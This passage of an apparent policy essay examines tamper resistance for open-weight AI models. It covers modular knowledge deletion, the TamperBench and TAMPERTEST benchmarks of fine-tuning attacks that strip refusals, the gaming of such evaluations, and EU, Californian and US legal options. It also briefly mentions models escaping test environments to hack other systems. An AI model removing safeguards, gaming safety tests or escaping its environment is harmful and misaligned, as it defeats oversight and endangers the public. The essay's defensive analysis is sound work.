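After training, the developer can delete any combination of modules, so a single run with four modules yields 16 possible versions of the model. The main experiment used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million for each specialist subject. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as never training on that subject, and the model's general performance stayed close to normal.

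A model can still have some ability to predict text about a "removed" topic. Roland and colleagues score this ability as the fraction of its training an ordinary model would need to predict the same text equally well. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, a model with one topic deleted scored 0.61 on that topic, and a model whose training data had excluded the topic scored 0.65. Both scores are probably this high because much of the skill in predicting any story comes from general knowledge of language.

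The team also tried to restore the deleted subjects by fine-tuning. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did, but fine-tuning mostly undid the effects of a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. The attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth as many as in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues describe this as a limited adversary and expect a better-equipped one to recover part of the knowledge.

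They repeated the training at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the deleted subject. That is a good sign, but larger models still have more knowledge of it in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues note in a blog post on the work. They trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and even 5 billion weights is small next to a model such as gpt-oss-120b.

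GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering is that it handles missing labels better. The internet has not been fully labelled by subject, so any filter will miss some documents, and the model will learn from them. When the researchers removed the labels from half of their data, scores on the deleted subjects were 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM, where lower is better. They think that once a module has begun to specialize, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

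A simpler alternative is to train a model on filtered data and then teach each specialist subject to a small add-on, using a common technique called LoRA. In the main experiment this worked about as well as GRAM, although performance fell when several add-ons ran together. The developer could publish the filtered model and keep the add-ons private.

For an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the sensitive modules from the file, because any user could switch disabled modules back on. Separate modules are a little like the separate memory in which some Linksys routers kept their radio limits. But Linksys had to leave the radio settings in the router and protect them, whereas an AI developer can withhold the virology module and publish the rest. An attacker would then have to teach the model virology, as with a filtered model.

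The effect on harmless fine-tuning is still unclear. The remaining weights contain no mechanism that hinders further training, so a business should be able to fine-tune the published model normally. But Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predict text. They do not yet know how the method interacts with the later training that turns such a model into a chat assistant, which could strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will.

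## Measuring how much tampering a safeguard withstands

Researchers have tested these training methods with different attacks and metrics, so it is hard to tell which method works best or whether any works well enough. A legal duty would need a common test and a pass mark. The FCC's rules are only a partial guide, because the agency had a detailed laboratory test for the radio but none for the lock that protected it.

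### The FCC's laboratory test

Most of the limits on a 5 GHz radio are fixed numbers in units that are the same in every laboratory. The eCFR's *Unlicensed National Information Infrastructure Devices* (2026) limits transmit power to 250 milliwatts in the bands shared with radar. A device in those bands must listen to a channel for 60 seconds before using it, leave within 10 seconds if it detects radar, and stay away for at least 30 minutes.

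Radar detection was much harder to test. According to NTIA, federal officials tested prototypes from three manufacturers in 2004 and concluded that most of the detection programs recognized only the signals listed in the draft test. The officials therefore randomized the test signals, which the industry opposed, and NTIA later checked the procedure against working military radars. Casper and colleagues see a similar risk that AI developers could game an evaluation with superficial safeguards.

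The radar test uses random signals, and even a good device will miss some, so the pass mark is statistical. A device must detect at least 60% of the signals of each short-pulse type and average 80% across the four types. This is reasonable because radar keeps transmitting, so a device that misses one signal can detect a later one. An attacker can keep trying to defeat a safeguard and needs to succeed only once, so a test of tamper resistance has to use the worst result rather than the average.

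The FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2015) lists documenting the method as the only duty for the software lock. One company's filing, *Software Security Description*, reproduces the FCC's statement that it "did not adopt any specific standards" for software security. Asked about encryption, the company replied: "No encryption, but wifi firmware is a binary code." A pass mark for tamper resistance would require a numerical threshold, whereas the FCC used a questionnaire.

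### What a test for AI models has to specify

Safes are a closer comparison than routers for measuring tamper resistance. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) describes the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer knows what kind of attack the safe withstood and can decide whether that is enough, without assuming the safe is unbreakable.

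For a model, the regulator would first have to choose which harm to measure. A refusal test measures how readily the model answers harmful requests, while a knowledge test measures whether it answers hazardous questions correctly. A model trained on filtered data might agree to help with a pathogen but give useless advice, so it would look unsafe on the first test and safe on the second.

The regulator would also have to specify the attacker's data and experience, as well as the number of training steps, because an attacker with good data and experience can achieve more in each step. A tester who starts with the costly biology dataset used in *Deep Ignorance* is imitating an attacker who found it online rather than one who had to create it. Either assumption is defensible, but the two could produce very different results.

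*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves may be able to bypass its safeguards more easily by methods that leave the weights unchanged. A certificate that covered only fine-tuning would have to make that limit clear.

Finally, the test needs a rule for how much general ability a model must keep for an attack to count as successful. A model that has lost its refusals but cannot write a coherent paragraph is not very dangerous.

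### TamperBench

The closest thing to a common test is *TamperBench*, which researchers from FAR.AI (an AI safety organisation), the University of Waterloo and other institutions released in February 2026. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Two kinds fine-tune the model on harmless data to imitate accidental damage to its safeguards, six train it on harmful data, and one alters its internal activations while it runs. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with extra defences, including TAR.

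The researchers measured harm with StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests with a scoring method. A grading model scores each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the tested model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. They measured general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. For each attack on each model, they tried 40 variations and reported the highest harm score among those that lowered the exam score by no more than 10%.

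Without that limit on lost ability, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored only 18% on the exam, down from 59%. It complied with harmful requests, but the researchers doubted that such a damaged model could give an attacker much practical help.

Even with the limit, each of the 21 models was vulnerable to at least one attack. Their worst scores were all above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights had worst scores of 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models did no better in a smaller set of trials, where Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93.

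TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the ordinary Llama model. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the exam, while the ordinary model scored about 45%. Answers in the wrong format explain some of this difference, but the TAR model also got more questions wrong.

TamperBench measures how much ability a model loses relative to its own starting score. This makes sense for judging an attack, but if a legal test used the same measure, a developer could pass with a model that was nearly useless to begin with. The test would also need a minimum ability score, set by how well the same model performs without the safeguard.

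The team also applied seven published defences to three models each. None withstood the full range of attacks while preserving the model's ability. Two cut the Llama models' exam scores to below 10%, and attacks still produced average harm scores of at least 0.70.

A defence's measured performance can depend heavily on the attacker's budget. In one comparison, the researchers limited the attack to 64 steps with mostly harmless training data. A defence called Booster, tuned against this attack, reduced the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, the harm score was at least 0.82 for every version of Booster and TAR in the comparison. A regulator that used the weaker attack as its test could certify a safeguard that offers almost no protection against a more determined attacker.

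The score also depends on the grading model. Averaged over the malicious attacks, Qwen3-4B scored 0.76 with one grader and 0.62 with another. If the legal limit were 0.70, Qwen3-4B would fail with the first grader and pass with the second. The law would therefore have to specify the grader, and replacing an outdated one could change which models comply.

The results for accidental tampering suggest that it should have its own pass mark. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harm score of 0.35, and a version with a defence called CRL had 0.26. After malicious attacks, both averaged 0.85. CRL therefore gives some protection to a business that weakens its model's safeguards by mistake, but not against an attacker, and a single combined score would hide that benefit.

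### Claimed and tested resistance

Researchers who invent a defence are usually the first to test it, and others have often found it weaker than reported. *TamperBench*, citing the review by Casper and colleagues, says that defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Outside testers have found that the best methods last only several hundred steps.

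Some of this gap may come from comparing different units. Casper and colleagues wrote that defence papers report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of *examples*, and compared this with several hundred *steps* in outside tests. Each step usually processes many examples. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples make about 313 steps, so a paper that reports 10,000 examples and a tester who finds 313 steps may not disagree.

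Units do not explain the whole gap, however, because the early claim for TAR was stated in steps. Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR and another defence, mostly within the limits set by the original papers, and found that small changes to the test made both much less effective than first reported.

*Deep Ignorance* makes the strongest current claim, reporting that models trained on filtered data withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. That figure comes from the team that built the models. TamperBench doesn't show whether it would hold up, because its experiments covered only safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests.

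A regulator should therefore want someone other than the developer to run the test. Open weights make this easier because anyone can download the exact file that a developer released, whereas NTIA bought 5 GHz devices off the shelf to be sure that it was testing what consumers received. But nobody can recall a model after publication, so the most important test has to happen before then. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

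### TamperTest and the shape of a failure

Many evaluations measure a model only before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) object in *TAMPERTEST* that this doesn't show how long the safeguard lasted. A model that stays safe for 400 steps and then fails is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state.

Their alternative is to test the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At each point they multiply a safety score by a capability score, and then add up the results over the run:

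$$\text{TRI}=\int_{0}^{T}\text{safety}(t)\times\text{capability}(t)\,dt$$

- $t$ is the number of fine-tuning steps so far, and $T$ is the length of the attack, here 500 steps.
- $\text{safety}(t)$ is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong at step $t$.
- $\text{capability}(t)$ is its average score on three tests of general knowledge, truthfulness and reasoning.
- TRI stands for tamper resistance integral. The integral sign means the area under the curve, which the researchers estimate from their six measurements.

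Because the researchers multiply the two scores, a model must be both safe and capable to score high. They multiply at each step, instead of averaging each score over the run first, because a model could otherwise do well by being safe at one time and capable at another.

The 11 models tested scored between 0.145 and 0.358. These figures appear to be averages per step, since a total over 500 steps would be far larger. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, which had no special defence against tampering, scored highest, and TAR scored lowest. TAR's safety score alone was 0.917, but its capability score was only 0.144.

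TAR's safety score is suspiciously high because it means the model got only about 8% of the hazardous questions right, when guessing would get about 25%. The model may often have failed to give a valid answer, as it did in 22% of its exam responses in TamperBench. An automatic test can easily count invalid answers as evidence of safety.

Small differences in the score also mean little. One defended Llama model scored 0.321 and a comparable undefended one scored 0.316. When Dahlgren and Muhamed changed only the number of examples per step in the attack, the undefended model's score moved by 0.022, more than four times the gap between the two models. They used only 100 questions from each test, so chance alone can shift a score near 50% by about ten percentage points in either direction.

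A single total also doesn't show when the safeguard fails. For example, two models could get the same total over a 500-step attack. In the first, safety times capability falls steadily from 0.54 to 0.18. In the second, it stays at 0.54 for 250 steps, then drops at once to 0.18.

| Fine-tuning steps | Steady decline | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 300 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
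| 500 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Average over the run | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Both models' scores average 0.36, or 180 summed over the run. After 200 attack steps, the second model has lost nothing and the first has lost about a quarter of its score. At 300 steps, the second model is weaker. A regulator who saw only the average would treat them as equal, so a legal test should set a minimum score at every point up to the chosen attack budget.

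The final figure of 0.18 is also ambiguous. Suppose a model starts with a safety score of 0.72 and a capability score of 0.75, for a product of 0.54. If its safety score falls to 0.24 and its capability score doesn't change, the product is 0.18, and the attacker has a capable model with hazardous knowledge. The product is also 0.18 if capability falls to 0.25 and safety doesn't change, but then the attacker has a broken model. The safeguard failed in the first case and arguably worked in the second, so a developer should have to report the two scores separately.

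### What "sufficiently robust" could mean in law

If a law required safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" against tampering, a court or regulator could interpret this as withstanding a fixed number of tampering steps, imposing a minimum cost on the attacker, or using the best available method. Each standard would change differently as computing gets cheaper.

A fixed number of training steps is the simplest limit to write down and check, but steps vary in size, unlike milliwatts. A thousand steps with 64 examples each use twice as much data as a thousand with 32, so the law would have to define a step too. A fixed number would also protect less over time as computing gets cheaper. Each 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 34 chip-hours, which would cost about $100 at an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same attack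 would cost about $25 after four years, but a model that resisted it would still pass.

A rule that sets a minimum cost for attackers comes closer to the law's purpose, because attackers care more about money and effort than about the number of steps. The rule would become stricter for developers as computing got cheaper, since a safeguard would have to withstand more steps to impose the same cost. The table compares the three rules under the same assumptions.

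| Pass mark | What a new model must withstand today | What a new model must withstand in four years | Cost of the attack in four years on a model that just passed today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 10,000 steps | $25 |
| $100 of computing | 10,000 steps | 40,000 steps | $25 |
| Best available method | As much as the best method can | As much as the best method can by then | A quarter of today's cost, whatever that is |

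A cost of $100 would deter few people. At the same prices, a $10,000 minimum would require a safeguard to withstand a million training steps, a hundred times as many as *Deep Ignorance* tested. A threshold high enough to deter people might therefore amount to a ban on releasing capable open-weight models, unless it also counted the cost of data and skilled work.

Those obstacles may not last, though. A published dataset would remove one, and the necessary skill may become easier to obtain. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that if an attacker has an AI model that can do the engineering, tamper resistance mostly means increasing the resources the attacker needs. A regulator would have to estimate how much help such models give and revise that estimate as the models improve.

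It is also hard to prove a minimum cost for removing a safeguard. If a tester breaks the safeguard for $500, the regulator knows that removing it costs no more than $500. If the tester spends $10,000 and fails, someone else may still find a way to remove it for $100, because the failure is evidence of resistance only to the kinds of attack the tester tried.

A published model's safeguard gets cheaper to remove every time the price of computing falls, whereas a router that met the FCC's power limit when it was new will normally still meet it years later. The law could require the cost of removing a safeguard to stay above a minimum for a set period. If computing prices halved every two years, a safeguard that had to cost at least $10,000 to remove five years after release would need to cost about $57,000 to remove at release.

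A duty to use the best available method wouldn't require anyone to choose a number, and it would become stricter as research produced better methods. But it doesn't guarantee any particular level of protection. If the best method can withstand only an attack that takes few resources, a developer can comply by using it and still leave the public exposed.

It may also be hard to say which method is best. In its February 2026 abstract, *TamperBench* named Triplet as a leading defence. The abstract of the version for a conference that August no longer named a leader and concluded that current defences "largely fail to withstand attack sweeps". A developer that chose Triplet in spring because of the first abstract would have had a weaker case for it by autumn. And if filtering turned out to be best, companies that start from a finished model could not comply.

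The most workable option is probably a cost threshold that a regulator updates every year, with a certificate as specific as a safe's TL-15 rating. The certificate would state the harm, the attacker's budget and starting data, the number of attempts, the ability that remained and the date. The tester should choose some of the attacks without telling the developer in advance, for the same reason officials varied the radar signals. Accidental tampering could have a separate, lower threshold, which existing methods have a better chance of meeting.

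The law would also have to allow time to develop the test. The FCC required radar avoidance in parts of the 5 GHz range in November 2003, but according to NTIA, the final test procedure was not ready until June 2006. In the meantime, manufacturers could not certify devices under the new rules, and the FCC had to extend the transition period for one of the bands by a year.

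## Where the law can act once weights are public

The FCC could enforce its router rule because every maker needed equipment authorization before importing or selling a device in the US. Users can download an open-weight model for free, so nobody has to import or sell it, and anyone with a copy can pass it on without asking the developer. A law on tamper-resistant safeguards therefore has to apply at some point other than import or sale.

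### Developers, hosting platforms, cloud providers and users

The developer has the most control, but only until it publishes the weights. Before release, it can filter the training data, test the model against fine-tuning attacks, and postpone or cancel the release. Afterwards, it cannot push changes to copies people have downloaded, as a router maker can send new firmware to devices already in homes. A duty on developers therefore has to take effect before release, as equipment authorization does. It also works best against a company with customers and assets in the country, because a regulator has little leverage over an individual who uploads a file and earns nothing from it.

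Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub are the closest equivalent to shops that sell routers. They can remove a file quickly, but that does not affect copies people have already downloaded. In March 2023 someone leaked Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers, as a torrent that people could share directly with each other. Meta sent takedown requests, but the weights stayed in circulation. Platforms also have trouble telling whether a model's safeguards still work, because weight files carry no mark comparable to the FCC identification number that a shop can look for on a router.

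Cloud providers rent out computers that can fine-tune or run a model, and they know who pays the bill and can close an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs. Removing safeguards takes so little computing power that it would rarely appear in such reports. Cloud rules would restrict people who want to run the largest open-weight models more than people with a small model on a laptop, because the largest models need several data-centre chips.

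The user commits the harmful act, and criminal law already covers computer break-ins, child sexual abuse material and biological weapons, whatever tools the offender used. The FCC also targeted users when it proposed fines for the wireless companies in San Juan. But investigators could find those companies by tracing their transmitters' signals. A model on a private computer emits nothing that an inspector could trace, so authorities can usually act against its user only after the harm, if at all.

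Derek Slater, a technology-policy specialist, proposes that duties should follow actual knowledge and control. By that standard, a developer would be responsible for its tests and its decision to release, and a hosting platform would be responsible for a file once somebody has told it what the file does. It would be hard to hold the developer responsible for everything an anonymous stranger later does to the weights. However, this standard gives companies a reason not to find out about problems, since a developer that never tries a fine-tuning attack can say it did not know how easily its safeguards fail. A law based on Slater's principle would therefore also need a duty to test before release, while the developer still has full control.

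### The EU Code of Practice

The closest European rule is Measure 5.1 in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign the chapter commit to safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The measure gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of such pressure and requires signatories to take their release strategy into account.

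Signing the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, and it presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 calculations. Providers that don't sign the Code must still comply by other means. OpenAI signed, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Meta, then one of the best-known publishers of open weights, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

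The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They took systemic risk to mean risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and they warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of others. They asked the Commission to update the threshold or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. Limiting the duties to the most advanced models makes sense for closed models but could leave a gap for open ones. An open-weight model six months behind the frontier might escape the duties even though its users can remove its safeguards, which customers of a closed frontier model can't do.

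Only the Commission enforces the Act's rules for these models, and it has been able to use its full powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require mitigations, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission enforces the Act rather than the Code, so a breach of Measure 5.1 matters mainly as evidence that a provider has not met its legal duties. A recall would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

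The Commission doesn't approve models in advance. Signatories must confirm their general safety framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market, and must also carry out a full risk assessment before doing so. They then report what they did. This process is more like the FCC's software questionnaire than its laboratory tests, although the Commission can run its own evaluation afterwards.

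Measure 5.1 can be read in two ways for open weights. On the strict reading, publishing the weights raises the standard because an attacker can make unlimited attempts. No published defence has withstood the full range of attacks in TamperBench, so on this reading a developer could not release any model that would be too dangerous without its safeguards. The chapter gives this reading some support, since signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk and recognise the importance of the precautionary principle.

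On the lenient reading, "sufficiently" depends on what is possible for the chosen kind of release, so a developer that uses the best available defence has done enough, even if that defence is weak. Supporters can cite the chapter's statement that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art", and its encouragement of targeted methods, such as reducing biosecurity risks without unduly damaging useful biomedical abilities.

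The lenient reading fits poorly with the procedure signatories must follow, which is to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, add mitigations if it is not, and then assess the risk again. If the risk is still unacceptable after the developer has used the best defence known, the developer hasn't completed the procedure. The strict reading is too broad if it means that every open-weight model needs strong tamper-resistant safeguards, since a model that would be little help to an attacker even after tampering may pass without them. It is therefore better, under Measure 5.1, to ask whether the risk would be acceptable with the safeguards removed. If it would not, the developer can withhold the weights, and the measure lists doing so initially as one possible mitigation.

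People who tamper with a model mostly fall outside these rules. Signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with "downstream modifiers", but under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a modifier normally becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 300 million tokens, the amount of text in the *Deep Ignorance* attacks, takes about 1.8 × 10^20 calculations, at roughly six per weight per token. If the original training took 10^25 calculations, the threshold would be more than 18,000 times that amount.

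### California's law on marking AI-generated media

California already requires a form of tamper resistance, but for labels on media rather than for a model's refusals. The state's AI Transparency Act requires developers to put a latent disclosure, a machine-readable mark that shows where the media came from, in images, video and audio that their systems create or alter. The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". It gives the developer's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. The marking duty does not cover text, so it does not apply to text-only models.

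A readable mark is a much clearer target for the law than harmful help from a model, because an image either carries the mark or doesn't, and the Act requires developers to offer a free tool that checks for it. In that respect the mark resembles a router's radio limit. Honest users also lose little, because the mark does not restrict what they can make.

The legislature passed the original Act in 2024 and has changed it twice. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the Act's start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for hosting platforms. SB 1000 then rewrote much of the Act. The bill became law on 30 September 2026 as chapter 861 and took effect immediately, according to the bill record published by CalMatters (2026).

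The Act originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 extended it to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, including a hobbyist who puts a fine-tuned image generator online. The bill made one concession to small developers, who can direct people to somebody else's checking tool instead of building their own.

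The duty to mark applies "to the extent it is technically feasible", and it is unclear how much that requires of open-weight developers. If a separate program adds the mark after the model has made the image, a user can leave that program out. A developer can instead train the model to produce marked images, which makes the mark harder to avoid, but further training may remove it. A court could decide that no mark in an open model can be extraordinarily difficult to remove and that the duty therefore does not apply. Or it could require developers to get as close to that standard as they can, which would favour the trained-in mark. The words "to the extent" fit the second reading better.

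Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote SB 1000, accepted that some marking methods are not yet robust against deliberate attack or even ordinary file compression. His statement appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), a June analysis of the bill.

### Irrevocable licences

The original Act also tried to control what happened after release. A developer that licensed its system had to require, by contract, that the licensee preserve the system's ability to mark its output. If the developer learned that a licensee had removed this ability, it had to revoke the licence.

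Cancelling a person's copyright licence because they disabled a watermark conflicts with common open-source licences. Apache 2.0, which developers use for many open-weight models, grants a copyright licence that is expressly perpetual and irrevocable. It also lets people modify the work and pass it on, and each recipient gets permission directly from the original contributors. If a developer instead writes a new licence that it can cancel for this reason, many people will no longer consider the model open source, and businesses may hesitate to build on something they could lose.

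GitHub and its allies objected to the licensing clause while SB 1000 was before the legislature. The final text is much easier for open-weight developers to follow than either earlier version.

| | Original Act | SB 1000 in June 2026 | SB 1000 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | More than a million monthly visitors or users | Any that are publicly accessible in California | Any that are publicly accessible in California |
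| Developer's duty when licensing | Require marking by contract | Put the requirement in the licence terms | Tell licensees about their legal duties |
| Developer's duty on learning of a breach | Revoke the licence | End an identifiable licensee's permission within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, either end an identifiable licensee's permission or send a notice |

The option to send a notice removes most of the conflict. A developer that has granted an irrevocable licence can tell the licensee that the modified system breaks the law. The licensee must then repair the system or stop using and sharing it, and report back within 96 hours. If the licensee doesn't report or refuses to comply, the developer informs the state's Attorney General. The developer doesn't have to withdraw the licence, because the restriction comes from the statute and a copyright licence doesn't entitle anyone to break other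 laws.

The developer also has no duty to monitor or investigate its licensees. Most people who download weights are anonymous to the developer, so the clause will mainly affect companies that name the model they built on and anyone whom others report. This follows Slater's principle closely, and it means the clause has almost no effect on someone who strips out the mark in private.

Some tension remains because open-source licences let people change a program in any way they like, while Californians may no longer share an image generator after changing this one feature. But the restriction is narrow, like the FCC's rule when a router's owner can replace the firmware but can't raise the transmit power.

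### Hosting platforms from January 2027

From 1 January 2027, hosting platforms may not "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that does not place the required disclosures. The definition of a hosting platform covers any website or application that offers source code or weights for download to Californians, whether paid or free. It sets no minimum size, so a university that hosts a copy of a model archive could qualify as well as Hugging Face.

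SB 1000 changed the effect of this clause without amending it. When the Act covered only systems with a million users, a platform had to consider only a few well-known developers. The clause now seems to cover image, video and audio generators from anyone in the world, including altered copies of models that originally complied.

Much depends on the word "knowingly". A platform can't tell from the weight file whether a model marks its output. It would have to run the model and check the results, which the Act does not expressly require. A platform most clearly knows when it has received a specific complaint with evidence. It is less clear whether it knows when an uploader advertises in the model's description that the watermark is gone, but no employee has read the description.

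The penalties are also hard to predict. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each further day counts as a new violation for developers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and recorders. The California Legislature did not extend this daily rule to hosting platforms. If one unlawful model counts as one violation, a platform risks $5,000, which would hardly deter it. If each download by a Californian counts separately, 1,000 downloads would cost the platform $5 million.

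Platforms that worry about the higher figure may act as router makers did, because it is easier to refuse image generators from unknown uploaders or block visitors from California than to check each model. The legislature has not asked for either, just as the FCC did not ask for a ban on OpenWrt. Official guidance could reduce this risk by stating that a platform may rely on an uploader's declaration until it receives a credible complaint.

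### Proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals for frontier AI models that Congress had in early December 2026, none of which was law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

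They judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strictest of the three. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

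That is the nearest American counterpart to equipment authorization, and the timing suits open weights because an evaluator inside the company could fine-tune the refusals away before release and see what the model can do without them. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, but the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described this power as one for serious and immediate dangers. A company can obey such an order for a closed model by switching off its servers, but if the order arrives a week after an open model is published, it can only stop further distribution.

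Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would come closest to licensing, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers but sets no binding federal safety standards.

A bill written for closed models may not work as intended for open ones. An earlier text of the FRONTIER Act, dated July (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026), counts unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and unauthorized modification of them among critical safety incidents. For a closed model, these would be theft or an attack. The developer of an open-weight model has authorized everyone to download and modify it, so on a literal reading, someone could strip out its safeguards without causing an incident of this kind.

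The same text deals better with a familiar defence of open releases. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if the source is something other than an AI foundation model. A developer could therefore cite a textbook, but could not excuse a dangerous release on the grounds that a rival's open-weight model already gives the same answers.

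One objection to government testing of open models is that criminals will use an altered version, not the one the government tested. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes this objection but supports testing. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered.

This is a good objection to testing only the finished model. But a government can also test an altered version and use the results to decide whether to allow the release. It would then be judging whether the model is safe to release, and the developer would not have to prove that nobody can remove the safeguards.

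### Liability for modified models

A law can also make developers pay after harm occurs. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The clearest example, which Jacobs used to argue for the bill, is of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Nobody asked those models to do this, and the developer was running them.

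Modified open-weight models fit this description less well. Suppose a criminal removes a model's refusals and tells it to break into a hospital's network. A court would have to decide whether the altered model still counts as the developer's, and then whose intention matters, since the criminal intended the break-in and the developer did not. If Congress wants to make developers liable for modified models, or to protect them from liability, the safest course is to say so in the bill.

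A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, would make developers that release weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later use or modified version, for five years after release. Strict liability means victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless or that the model had a defect. The bill is separate from the SAFE AI Act.

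The developer could hardly argue that the removal of safeguards was unforeseeable, given how many altered models are already online. It would also bear the risk that other liable developers can't pay. The bill makes all the frontier developers in a chain jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the full amount from any one of them. The developers then divide the cost according to how much of the harm each caused. Suppose two developers owe $1 billion, and a court finds that the company that modified the model caused 90% of the harm. If that company is bankrupt, the original developer pays the full $1 billion and can't recover the other company's $900 million share.

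A clear advantage of liability over a technical duty is that no regulator has to set a pass mark. Each developer decides how much to spend on safeguards, and one that expects them to fail can leave dangerous knowledge out of the model or keep the weights private. But a company can lose only what it owns, and a pandemic would cost far more than most developers could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit deters them less than the size of the harm would justify. Liability may therefore stop a large company from publishing weights but not a small one with few assets. Compulsory insurance would reduce this difference if insurers were willing to sell it.

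### Developers in other countries

Most capable open-weight models now come from China, as Hedlin notes, so a duty that binds only American developers would not cover many of them. It might also push users towards Chinese models if tamper-resistant ones are harder to fine-tune.

Legislators can write laws that apply to foreign AI developers. The EU's rules cover any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and California's cover systems that people in the state can access. But to enforce a fine, a regulator needs the developer to have something within its reach, such as a local office, paying customers or a cloud business. A developer that only gives away weights may have none of these.

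The US could instead act on the companies that distribute foreign models. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used its powers over foreign technology to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky and, from a later date, updates to it. It did not penalize people who kept using the software. The government might similarly bar American hosting platforms and cloud providers from offering a particular foreign model. Such a ban would be less effective than the one on Kaspersky, because a weight file keeps working without updates, while antivirus software soon becomes useless. The powers also rest on an emergency law that exempts imports of "information or informational materials", and a developer or platform could argue that this exemption covers weights.

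A domestic duty would still cover the models that American companies release, and rules for platforms and cloud providers apply wherever a model comes from. But the benefit of any one country's rule is limited by the best model people can get elsewhere. If a foreign model without safeguards is just as capable, a lock on the American one protects very few people.

### Export controls and free speech

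Export controls cover technology that leaves a country, but they have generally not applied to technology that is already public. US rules exempt most published technology and software. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control the weights of some of the most powerful closed models. The rule excluded open weights, and the department announced that May that it would rescind it. To cover open models, the government would have to require a licence to publish weights, since a file on a public website is available in every country at once.

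The US tried something similar with encryption in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a controlled export and required a licence to put its source code on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled in his favour, finding that his source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a requirement to get government permission before speaking. US courts rarely accept prior restraints. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first, so *Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than people often suppose.

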